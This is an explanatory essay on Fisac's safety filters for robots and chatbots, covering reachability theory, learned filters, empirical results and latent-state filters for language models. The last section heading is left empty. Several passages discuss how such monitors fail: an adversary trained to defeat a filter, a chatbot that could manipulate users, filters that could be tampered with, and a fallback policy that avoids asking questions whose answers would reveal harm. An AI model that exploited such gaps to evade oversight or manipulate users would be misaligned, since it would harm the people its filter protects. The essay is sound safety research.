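# Jaime Fisac's safety filters for robots and generative AI, and what they guarantee

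## What is a safety filter, and what does it guarantee?

A safety filter monitors the actions an autonomous system proposes and replaces any that would make a later failure unavoidable. Engineers put them on drones, walking robots and self-driving cars, between the software that decides what to do and the motors that carry it out. The decision-making software can be of any design, including a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the filter checks every action it proposes.

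Jaime Fernández Fisac has worked on the theory of these filters since his early research on drones. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, worked as a research scientist at the self-driving car company Waymo, and joined the Princeton faculty in August 2020. He directs the Safe Robotics Lab there, which aims to make robots and AI systems safe around people, with guarantees that the public can understand. The lab's members write that safety "means more than a low probability of failure". Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University have also proposed filters for language models, which have no position or speed to monitor.

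In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) distinguish between probabilistic and robust guarantees. For a probabilistic guarantee, the designer assumes how likely each disturbance is and keeps the chance of failure below some small number, so failures can happen even when every assumption holds. For a robust guarantee, the designer assumes only a limit on the disturbances, and the system must avoid failure under every disturbance within that limit. They accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into things, but are warier of one for cars, because the events that kill people on roads are often so rare that they barely register in a statistical assessment.

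### Why obeying the rules now is not enough

A filter needs a description of the system's state, the numbers needed to predict what happens next, such as position and speed. The designer then defines a failure set, which contains the states the system must never enter, such as collisions. A safety margin, written g(x), measures how far a state x is from the failure set and is negative inside it. For a car, g can be the distance to the obstacle ahead.

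A safety filter has to keep the system inside a safe set, a region from which the system can avoid failure forever. A filter that rejected only the actions leading straight into the failure set would be easy to build, but useless in many of the cases that matter. A drone that is still metres from a wall has not yet hit anything, but if it is flying too fast to turn or stop, a collision is already unavoidable.

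Finding a safe set is usually easy. A robot that never moves will never drive into anything, though Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return it. The hard part is finding the largest safe set, so that the filter leaves as much freedom as possible to the task policy, the rule that proposes actions to get the job done.

### The safety value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes this largest safe set by treating safety as a game. One player controls the system and tries to keep it out of the failure set. An imagined opponent controls the disturbance, which may include wind, worn motors, other people's movements and modeling errors, and tries to force the system into the failure set. The opponent must stay within the operational assumptions, which are the limits the designer states on what the environment and the people in it may do.

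Whether the system escapes is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed how to ask instead how close the pursuer gets to the evader. The answer for each starting state x is the safety value function V(x), the smallest safety margin that will ever occur from x if the system does its best against the worst permitted disturbance. The state is safe if V(x) is zero or more, but if V(x) is negative, a permitted disturbance can force a failure.

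The value function satisfies the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The function f is the model, which gives the next state from the current state x, the system's own action u and the disturbance d. V of that next state is the worst margin still to come. "Min over d" selects the most harmful disturbance within the assumed limit, and "max over u" selects the system's best action against it. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the result holds even if the disturbance is chosen in response to the action. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the resulting value and g(x), the current margin, so a collision happening now counts even if every later state is safe.

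To solve the equation, a computer starts at the end of some time horizon, where V equals g, and works backwards one step at a time until the values of V stop changing.

### A braking car

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s², needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If the obstacle is 12 m away, the safety margin is 12 m, but the value is only +2 m, the gap that would remain if the driver braked fully from this moment.

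Suppose the task policy proposes to hold the speed for 0.1 s. The car would cover 1 m, reducing the gap to 11 m and the value to +1 m, so the filter allows it. If the policy instead proposes to hold the speed for 0.3 s, the car would cover 3 m and the value would fall to −1 m. The car would still be 9 m from the obstacle and would not have broken any rule, but no braking could then prevent the crash, so the filter overrides the proposal and brakes.

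If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m. The same car with the same 12 m gap now starts with a margin of −0.5 m, so it is unsafe from the start. A filter designed for a dry road would let the car hold its speed until the gap was 10 m, then brake as hard as the wet road allowed and hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. A designer who assumes 4 m/s² from the start avoids this crash, but the car then brakes 2.5 m earlier than necessary on dry roads. The guarantee holds only if the car can brake at least as hard as the designer assumed, and a more cautious assumption reduces performance.

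### The filter's three parts and the proof

Hsu and colleagues show that a wide range of filters share a structure with three parts. The fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure. The safety monitor predicts whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after a proposed action. The intervention scheme determines what happens when an action fails this check. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback policy. In the car, the fallback policy is full braking, and the monitor computes whether full braking would still stop the car in time after the proposed action.

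The guarantee for a filter that switches in this way follows by induction. Let S be the set of states from which the fallback policy avoids failure forever under any permitted disturbances. No state in S is a failure.

By assumption, the system starts in S. Suppose it is in S at some step. If the proposed action passes the monitor's check, the next state is in S, because that is what the monitor checks. If the action fails the check, the filter applies the fallback policy. That policy avoids failure forever from any state in S, so it must also avoid failure forever from the next state it reaches, which is therefore in S too. The system stays in S in both cases, and the same argument applies at every later step.

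The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the task policy, which can be badly trained or even malicious. The monitor must never pass a dangerous action, but it may reject harmless ones, which reduces performance but not safety. The filter keeps the fallback policy available, even if it never runs.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Fisac's group, proves that constant overriding need not make a system worse at its job. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, have assumed that it does. The proof concerns a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest safe set. Such a filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy passes through it unaltered. Any policy that comes out of the filter is also safe,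 so it cannot beat the best safe one. A learner that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has therefore found the best safe policy overall. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, the filtered learners committed no violations during training and ended up performing as well as unfiltered ones or better.

The theorem covers only the learner's long-run performance, not how fast the learner reaches it. It also assumes the perfect filter, which Hsu and colleagues concede nobody can compute for most robots of practical interest.

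### What the proof assumes

The induction is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. The model f has to be correct, or its errors have to fall within the assumed disturbances. In Princeton Engineering's *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero* (2022), Fisac argues that no model will fully match the world, however careful the design or plentiful the data. The practical hope is to bound the gap between model and world.

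*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) shows how the bound can fail too. Fisac and his colleagues flew a small quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, under a learning controller with a safety override. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan that stood on the floor and pointed at the drone. The disturbance model did not include the airflow, which grew stronger the lower the drone flew. With the safety override alone, the drone entered the disturbed region and hit the ground several times. When the researchers added a component that compared the model's predictions with the drone's actual behavior, the system detected the discrepancy near the floor and the override kept the drone away. This repair is sensible, but it offers a different kind of protection from the theorem because it depends on detecting the broken assumption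 in time. An experiment with one fan in one laboratory cannot establish how often that will work.

The failure set must also be correct. If it includes walls but not glass doors, the filter won't stop a robot from driving into a glass door. And the system must start in a safe state. In the wet-road example, a filter installed when the car is 12 m from the obstacle can't prevent a collision, because the car is already in an unsafe state.

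The simple form of the proof also assumes that the system knows its own state. Hsu and colleagues extend it to systems that do not, by replacing the state with everything the system has learned from its sensors so far. For example, a robot in an unmapped building can reject any action that would prevent it from stopping within the space its sensors have already found to be free.

Hsu and colleagues write that guarantees of this kind promise only that, under stated conditions, a stated class of failures will not occur. They are responding to critics who sometimes object that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which is impossible. In his lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) calls these "if-then" guarantees and argues that they are valuable partly because they help with accountability. After a crash, investigators can establish whether the conditions were violated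 or the system failed while they held. His slides include a 2016 crash in which a Google car turned into the path of a bus that did not stop as expected. If the assumption about the bus had been explicit, someone could have questioned it beforehand, though stating it would not have prevented the crash by itself.

### Ways to build the monitor

The review by Hsu and colleagues compares several ways to build a monitor. If the value function V is known, the monitor only has to check whether V would stay at zero or above after the proposed action, under the worst disturbance. This gives the least restrictive filter, but it intervenes abruptly. It does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, so a task policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary will make the system jerk back and forth.

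Control barrier functions let a filter intervene gradually. A barrier function h is positive inside some safe set, usually smaller than the largest one, and the filter limits how fast h may fall, with a stricter limit the closer h is to zero. It then picks the action nearest to the proposed one that respects the limit. For the braking car, h can be the value function. If h may fall by at most twice its current value per second, a car at 10 m/s begins to brake when the gap is 15 m, gently at first. By the time the gap is 12 m, the car has slowed to about 9.6 m/s and the filter requires braking at about 2.2 m/s². The switching filter would have allowed full speed until the gap was 10 m, then applied the full 5 m/s². However, there is no general method for finding a barrier function for a complicated machine.

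At each step, a rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and checks that the system reaches a state known to be safe, such as standstill, without failing on the way. It doesn't have to search for a function. If the model is uncertain, the filter simulates the whole set of possible outcomes. This method works for complicated systems, but a poor fallback policy will often fail the check, so the filter will intervene more than necessary.

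*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Fisac co-wrote, reports tests of several of these methods on a simulated car on a race track, with 100 trials each. The value function computed on a grid prevented collisions in every trial. Two barrier functions derived by hand did so in 68% and 86% of trials, and a method that combines barriers with rollouts did so in 73%. The barrier function that scored 68% ignored the limits on how hard the car can accelerate and turn, so it classified many states as safe when a collision was already unavoidable. Wang, Cohen and colleagues suspect that a smoothing approximation in their implementation hurt the combined method, so its score is weaker evidence about rollouts in general.

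### The cost of an exact answer

The grid computation is reliable, but it becomes impractical as variables are added because each one multiplies the number of grid points. With N points per variable and n variables, the computer must store and update N to the power n values. The simulated car has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Wang and colleagues used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 points would bring that to about 8 billion. Refining the grid also adds computation, because halving the spacing in all five dimensions multiplies the number of points by 32 and requires smaller time steps.

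Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for computing the value function on a grid at six variables in 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave the same limit in late 2026. The four-legged robots in Fisac's research need 36 variables. Even a coarse grid with ten points per variable would then have 10³⁶ points, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function for such robots instead.

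## What remains of the guarantee when the filter is learned and people are involved?

Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with simulated experience. A simulated robot acts, and the computer records each state, action, disturbance and next state. Training then adjusts a neural network's estimate of V until the two sides of the Isaacs equation roughly agree on the recorded steps. This avoids storing a value for every combination of 36 variables, but the network only approximates V and may be badly wrong in states the robot rarely visited in training.

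### The discounted safety equation

The Isaacs equation in its original form is poorly suited to learning because it has false solutions. For example, if no state has a margin below −5 m, then V = −10 m everywhere satisfies the equation, since the smaller of g(x) and −10 m is always −10 m. The grid computation avoids such solutions by starting from V = g. A neural network starts from random weights, so nothing in the equation prevents it from converging to a false solution.

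Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train on a time-discounted version instead:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The constant −10 no longer works, because part of the right-hand side is now the current margin g(x), and only one solution remains. If two guesses for V differ by at most 1 m in every state, putting each through the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ metres, because minima and maxima cannot widen a difference and γ shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds bring the two guesses within 1 cm of each other, and every starting guess converges to the same function. This argument assumes exact updates. A neural network's updates are approximate, so there is no proof that the network will reach the solution, even though only one exists.

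Discounting also makes V too high. Suppose a car has a margin of 4 m, and the worst disturbance will take it to −1 m at the next step and hold it there. The true value is −1 m, but the discounted value is 4 − 5γ. With γ = 0.7 that is +0.5 m, so a state that leads to failure looks safe. With γ = 0.99 it is −0.95 m. The discounted equation matches the original only as γ approaches 1, and the guesses converge more slowly as γ increases.

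### Training against an adversary

ISAACS trains three networks together: one that estimates the value, a fallback policy, and an adversary that chooses disturbances to cause failures. The adversary learns faster than the fallback policy, so it keeps the advantage of responding to whatever the policy does. Training also draws opponents from a leaderboard of earlier adversaries, so that the fallback policy does not learn to beat only the latest one.

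Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with five variables, few enough that they could also compute the exact answer on a grid. The learned value function wrongly marked states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. The learned fallback policy failed against the true worst disturbance when starting from 10.4% of the states where the exact policy succeeded.

They then compared three safety monitors, starting from 395 states in which the task policy alone would fail but the learned fallback policy could still prevent failure:

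- Checking the sign of the learned value kept the car safe in 94% of runs.
- Simulating the fallback policy against the learned adversary kept it safe in 99%.
- Calculating every position the car could reach under any permitted disturbance, over the next 50 steps, kept it safe in all of them.

Only the last monitor has a proven guarantee. Its calculation covers all the permitted disturbances, so the guarantee holds however poor the learned adversary or fallback policy is. The guarantee covers the 50 steps, and it extends indefinitely if the car can reach a region where it is known to be able to stay safe. The proof also requires a valid bound on the error from approximating the car's motion with linear equations. The implementation enlarged the disturbances by 5% to account for this error.

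This monitor intervenes more often than the exact solution would, because it guards against a set of futures at once. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter built for four-legged robots with 36 state variables. This gameplay filter returns to simulating a single match. Before accepting an action, it simulates that action followed by the fallback policy, with the learned adversary attacking throughout. If the robot loses the match, the filter switches to the fallback policy.

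A strategy that beats the worst possible adversary also beats every other, so one match against the learned adversary would be enough to test the strategy if that adversary really were the worst. In physical tests, people tugged at a walking robot with a rope. The robot stayed up in 7 of 10 runs with the filter and in none of 10 without it, though some of the tugs exceeded the 50 newtons the designers had assumed. The filter also prevented falls in all 10 runs over irregular ground, which the designers' assumptions did not cover.

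In simulation, the filtered robot stayed safe in 84% to 89% of 1,000 games against random disturbances. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a new adversary to defeat the filter, and the share of safe games fell to 3%. They warn against relying on the method alone for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

### Finishing the task as well

A filter that only avoids failure can keep a robot from completing its task. For example, a robot dog that has to jump a gap is safest if it never jumps. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for tasks in which the robot must reach a target safely and then never leave it.

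The method solves two games in sequence. The first finds the part of the target in which the robot can stay safely forever. For the jump, this excludes states in which the dog has reached the far side but is about to topple over. The second game finds the states from which the robot can reach that part, and counts entering the rest of the target as a failure. At each step, the filter stays as close to the proposed action as it can while keeping the relevant value from falling too fast.

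For exact values, and under a technical condition on the boundary of the winnable states, the filter provably works from almost every state in which the task is still winnable. Under any permitted disturbance, the task remains winnable, and once the robot has entered the target it stays there safely. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will ever enter the target, so a task policy could keep it outside forever without violating the theorem.

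In practice, the values come from adversarial reinforcement learning, and Oh and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not automatically extend to learned values and policies". In their 1,000 simulated races between model cars, the new filter avoided collisions in 98.0% of races, about the same as the 98.2% for a filter that only avoids failure. The new filter averaged 9.6 successful overtakes per race, compared with 1.0 for the other filter. The races included no disturbances, so they did not test how robust the filters are to them.

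In the jumping test, a simulated four-legged robot tried to cross a 25 cm gap while a trained adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons, anywhere on its body. With the new filter, the robot crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 runs. It succeeded in 63.3% with a filter that aimed for the far side but did not require it to remain safe there, and in 0.7% with a filter that only avoids failure, mostly because it never got across. Even with the new filter, the robot still failed in about one run in eight. If the filter had used exact values instead of learned ones, it would have prevented every failure that began in a winnable state.

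### Narrowing what a person may do

The disturbance in these games can also stand for a person. If the designer assumes that the person may do anything physically possible, the robot has to guard against all of it and often makes no progress. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this caution by accounting for what the robot will learn about the person as they interact.

In the main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The car watches the person's movements and updates the probability of each type. When a type's probability falls below a threshold, such as 20%, the filter stops guarding against movements that only that type could make. Once the Segway rider falls below the threshold,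 the filter allows for the person moving up to 2 m in the next second instead of 8 m.

The probabilities, called the belief, become part of the state. The Isaacs equation then covers the car's position and its belief together, and the belief determines which human actions are permitted. The calculation never rules out a type for good, because it includes the possibility that the type's probability will rise again. The car can also make a move that forces the person to reveal their type.

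The guarantee now rests on a new operational assumption, the inference hypothesis, which says that every action the person takes must fit at least one type the car still considers likely enough. A deceptive opponent can exploit the car's belief even while respecting this hypothesis. In one simulated run, the opponent alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to keep the car uncertain. The car turned left, and the opponent revealed itself as a pedestrian by moving to block it. The car then passed safely on the other side. An opponent that breaks the hypothesis is more dangerous, because it can make a movement the filter no longer guards against.

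Hu and colleagues found that, in a simplified version with five variables solved on a grid, the car had no failures in 1,000 trials while the hypothesis held. It finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a filter that guarded against both types throughout. When the person could act like a type to which the car assigned as little as 5% probability, the car failed in 3.3% of trials.

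The full version has 18 variables and a learned filter:

| Simulated person | Failures, belief-space filter | Failures, filter guarding against everything |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the hypothesis | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive, free to break it | 36.4% | 8.1% |
| Walking to a goal, with some randomness | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The cautious filter's 22.3% failure rate shows how much learning can weaken the guarantee, since an exact filter of that kind would not fail from a safe start. With every kind of person, the car using this filter also crashed or failed to finish within 10 seconds in more than half of the trials. The belief-space filter failed less often and finished on time more often as long as its assumption held. When the assumption broke, its failure rate was more than four times that of the cautious filter. Most pedestrians don't try to mislead a car into hitting them, so the last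 row is probably closer to ordinary traffic, but the simulated walker is still a model of a person.

### Bounding the failure rate by testing

A designer can still test a learned filter that has no proof. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests the belief-space filter and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to calculate a bound on its failure rate from the test runs.

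The tester draws N starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulates each run to the end and counts the failures, k. The tester also chooses β, the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The failure rate is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of at most k failures if the true failure rate were ε. When that probability is tiny, the results are strong evidence against a failure rate of ε or higher.

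With no failures, only the first term remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). To show a failure rate under 1% with 99.9% confidence, the tester needs 688 runs without a failure, since ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 ≈ 687.3. Showing a rate under 0.1% takes 6,905. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as many runs. If the test allows one failure, the 1% bound takes 920 runs instead of 688.

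Hu ran 20,000 simulations of the car and the deceptive pedestrian, each lasting up to 10 seconds, and counted 438 failures. At 99.999% confidence, this certifies a safe rate of 97.34%. In 338 of the failures, the pedestrian had broken the inference hypothesis. So Hu trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state, whether the hypothesis would hold, and repeated the test using only the states that passed. The failures fell to 107 and the certified safe rate rose to 99.21%. Part of this improvement comes from narrowing the guarantee, which no longer covers the roughly 4.7% of starting states that the classifier rejected. In those states, the car would have to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter.

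The bound holds only for runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. It does not cover starting states that the tester sampled rarely or never, or a real road that differs from the simulator. It is also an average over the sampled starts, so a car with a 1% failure rate could still crash every time in a situation that makes up 1% of the sample.

The guarantee also does not cover people who behave differently from the simulated one. Hu tested against a single fixed opponent and argues that less aggressive people will usually cause no more failures. This is plausible for ordinary pedestrians, but an opponent that is strong against one system can be much weaker against another. The gameplay filter stayed safe in 42% of games against an adversary trained to beat its fallback policy, but in only 3% against the one trained to beat the filter itself. People may also change their behavior in response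 to the filter, for example by stepping out more boldly once they learn that the car always yields.

### When the person is the driver

A person can also take the place of the task policy, and the filter then corrects what they do. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for drivers in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. A filter that waits until the last moment and then takes over completely can startle a driver, so this one adjusts the driver's inputs gradually.

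It relies on a learned function Q(x, u), the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the car takes action u now and the best actions afterwards. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ c V(x)

where c is a constant from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If c is 0.9 and the current value is 2 m, the action must preserve at least 1.8 m. This is the gradual limit of a control barrier function, with the value function as the barrier, so the corrections begin early and small. Because the network learns Q directly from driving, the filter needs no equations for the car's motion.

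The study split 83 participants into three groups: 29 drove with the new filter, 29 with a last-moment filter that used the same learned values, and 25 without help. Everyone drove for five minutes unassisted, ten minutes in their group's condition, and five more unassisted. Before the middle session, all participants were told only that they might receive AI assistance, so the unassisted group controlled for the effect of expecting help.

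The new filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Its drivers reported a significantly stronger sense of control and a smoother drive than drivers with the last-moment filter, whose sense of control fell once the assistance began. They were also more satisfied than both the last-moment group and the unassisted drivers, though their ratings of control and smoothness did not differ significantly from those of the unassisted drivers. Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter does not compromise human agency, but a study with groups this small could have missed a modest loss.

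Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and no groups differed significantly in collisions. One possible reason is that the researchers trained the filter with the other cars as ordinary traffic rather than as adversaries. A worst-case opponent could swerve into the driver's car at any moment, so a filter that guarded against one would never let the driver overtake.

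## How can a safety filter work on a chatbot, which has no physical state?

The harm from a chatbot's words usually comes later, through what a person does with them, so a filter has to predict the user as well as the chatbot. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose making these predictions in the latent state, the internal vector in which a neural network encodes what it has observed so far. For a chatbot, this can be the network's encoding of the conversation, which takes the place of a robot's position and speed.

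Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to put the food in a bowl and microwave it, but the child may pick a metal bowl, which can spark and start a fire. A filter that checked only the text would pass this advice because the words themselves are harmless, just as a filter that checked only whether a car was currently colliding would pass one already too close to an obstacle to stop. Bajcsy and Fisac want a filter that predicts the fire and changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

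### Values, needs and where failures come from

Bajcsy and Fisac separate a person's values from their needs. Values belong in the objective, the score that the AI tries to maximize. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are hard constraints that the AI must satisfy at all times. A system that only maximizes a score may accept a small risk of fire in exchange for a quicker recipe, a trade-off that a hard constraint would rule out.

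The failure set then contains the states in which a critical need is violated. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for its definition:

| Source | Whose need | How the AI learns of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | Everyone's | Designers write it down | Categories of harmful response |
| Common sense | Everyone's | The model absorbs it from training data | Not being electrocuted |
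| Direct feedback | One person's | The user states it | A severe allergy |
| Need reading | One person's | The AI infers it from behavior | A topic that distresses the user because of an undisclosed trauma |

As evidence for the common-sense route, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a user microwave popcorn, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4's response included the possibility that the bowl wasn't microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal. They also prompted the model to look for harm, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

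### The conversation as a game

The game has the same form as the one for robots, but the AI's action u is now a word, a sentence or an online operation, and the user's action d may be a reply, a thumbs-up or a purchase. The AI cannot see the user's thoughts or the kitchen, so its latent state z must represent everything it knows about both. A world model f predicts the next latent state from z, u, d and o, where o is anything else the AI observes, such as a web page.

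A virtual opponent plays the user and picks the most harmful action from D(z), the set of actions the designer allows it. This set is the operational assumption. If it contained everything a person could do, no state would be safe, because a child could put a metal bowl in the microwave whatever the chatbot said. The designer therefore has to narrow the set. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest, for example, leaving out actions that the user knows are harmful.

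That exclusion allows a warning to help. Before the warning, D(z) includes using a metal bowl by mistake. Afterwards, the latent state contains the warning, and the designer may assume that the child will not knowingly use a metal bowl, so the guarantee depends on the child heeding the warning.

The safety value function satisfies a new version of the Isaacs equation:

V(z) = max over u of [ min over d in D(z) of min{ g(z), E over o of [ V(f(z, u, d, o)) ] } ]

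The safety margin g now measures how far the latent state is from failure, and E denotes the average over the observations the AI might receive next.

### Theorem 1 and its first gap

The filter has the same three parts as a robot's. Its monitor computes a number Δ(z, u), which is zero or more if the fallback policy π could still avoid failure after action u. Bajcsy and Fisac's Theorem 1 concerns an AI that starts in a latent state z₀ from which, according to the monitor, the fallback policy can avoid failure. If the user stays within the permitted set, the filtered AI never enters a failure state, whatever its task policy proposes:

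If Δ(z₀, π(z₀)) ≥ 0 and dₜ ∈ D(zₜ) at every step, then zₜ ∉ F for all t ≥ 0

The argument is the same induction used for robots, with latent states in place of physical ones. It therefore holds only if a monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will succeed.

However, F is the set of latent states in which the AI judges that a failure may have happened. The theorem keeps the AI's representation of the conversation out of this set, which protects the child only if the AI recognizes every real failure and its world model is right. If the kitchen is on fire and the chatbot has no sign of it, the latent state can remain outside F and the theorem still holds. If the failure detector reacts only to signs of harm, a fallback policy could even satisfy the theorem by never asking questions whose answers might reveal harm.

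Bajcsy and Fisac chose this definition knowingly. They point out that a chatbot may be unable to detect the psychological effect of a racist remark, so a practical filter can only enforce safety according to the AI's assessment. A designer could narrow the gap between that assessment and actual safety by putting every state in which harm is possible into F, but a chatbot rarely has enough information to rule harm out, so the filter would intervene very often.

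### The average over observations

The equation for V leaves a second gap because it averages over what the AI might observe next. Suppose the current margin is comfortable and the AI is considering an action that leads to a state with a value of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8, so the action passes. But one time in ten, the system lands in a state from which the worst permitted user can force a failure. If the AI took such an action at each of ten turns, its chance of staying safe throughout would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

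Theorem 1 gives a non-probabilistic guarantee of safety at every step, so it requires a monitor that is right for every observation. A monitor built from the averaged equation does not meet that condition when the outcome depends on chance. Taking the minimum over observations instead of the average would give −1 and block the action, but the filter would then have to guard against every possible observation, however unlikely.

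Under this reading, the theorem still holds because it assumes an accurate monitor, but solving the equation perfectly would not always produce one.

### What Bajcsy and Fisac concede

For learned systems, Bajcsy and Fisac expect to be limited to "statistical assurances in the foreseeable future" rather than the theorem's guarantee, because it is so hard to say exactly what a learned model is uncertain about. Such assurances are weaker than if-then guarantees and still allow very rare events with dramatic consequences.

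They also worry that a system that predicts how people respond over a long conversation could use those predictions to manipulate them, perhaps for a third party's benefit. They reply that a safety filter considers all plausible reactions without estimating which is most likely, so its predictions are harder to exploit. This is a reasonable defense of the filter's user model, but a weaker one of the language model behind it, which may also be able to estimate which reactions are likely. They add that the filter must be secure against tampering, which will require standards and regulation.

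Their most optimistic argument is that these filters should improve as AI models do. A stronger model should recognize more hazards and predict people's reactions better, which would help with the first gap. But even a very capable model can't identify what a bowl is made of if nobody has mentioned it and no camera shows it.

### Latent filters for robots

Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon built working filters of this kind for robots. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) aim to prevent failures that people easily recognize but cannot write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

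Latent Safety Filters has three stages. First, a world model learns from recorded camera images and robot actions to encode each image as a latent state and predict the next state. Second, people or software label the images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the latent state. Its output serves as the safety margin. Third, reinforcement learning computes the value function and a fallback policy using the discounted safety equation. The robot practises only in sequences of latent states that the world model predicts, so it does not have to spill anything more.

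The researchers first tested a simulated car simple enough to have an exact solution. The image-based fallback policy avoided a collision from 96% of 250 starting states that were truly safe. A learned policy given the car's true state did so from 98.4%, so working from images lowered the success rate only slightly in this test.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the value function was negative by step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a problem until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

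The hardware test used an open bag of Skittles. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled the candy. They then filtered a task policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The robot spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were a single Skittle. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than anything in the training data.

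Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would assure safety only within the robot's representation of the world, which is the first gap. The second gap also applies, because their equation averages over the world model's predictions, though they note that a designer could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead. Their equation is also simpler than the game Bajcsy and Fisac propose for people, because it has no opponent.

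### Unfamiliar situations

The M&M's failures point to a wider problem: a world model can make confident predictions about situations it wasn't trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place. The value function learns from such predictions, so it rates the approach to the region as safe.

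Their fix adds a group of networks that each predict the next latent state. The predictions should agree where training data is plentiful and tend to disagree where it is scarce. The filter treats strong disagreement as itself a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold so that familiar situations rarely exceed it.

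Seo and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated arm pulling the middle block out of a stack, with 1,000 starting positions:

| | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The repair cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but more runs went unfinished. The threshold's statistical guarantee covers only how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, not how often the robot fails.

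The networks can also agree and be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car on ordinary ground and then added a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. When the difference between them grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states around its prediction and acts on the worst of them.

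In a test with a real robot arm and delayed camera images, this prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. But it reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. Cao and Bansal say it provides no formal safety guarantee. In simulations with a mismatched world model, the uncertainty-aware filter still had the lowest failure rate, though it often stalled.

### What the latent state leaves out

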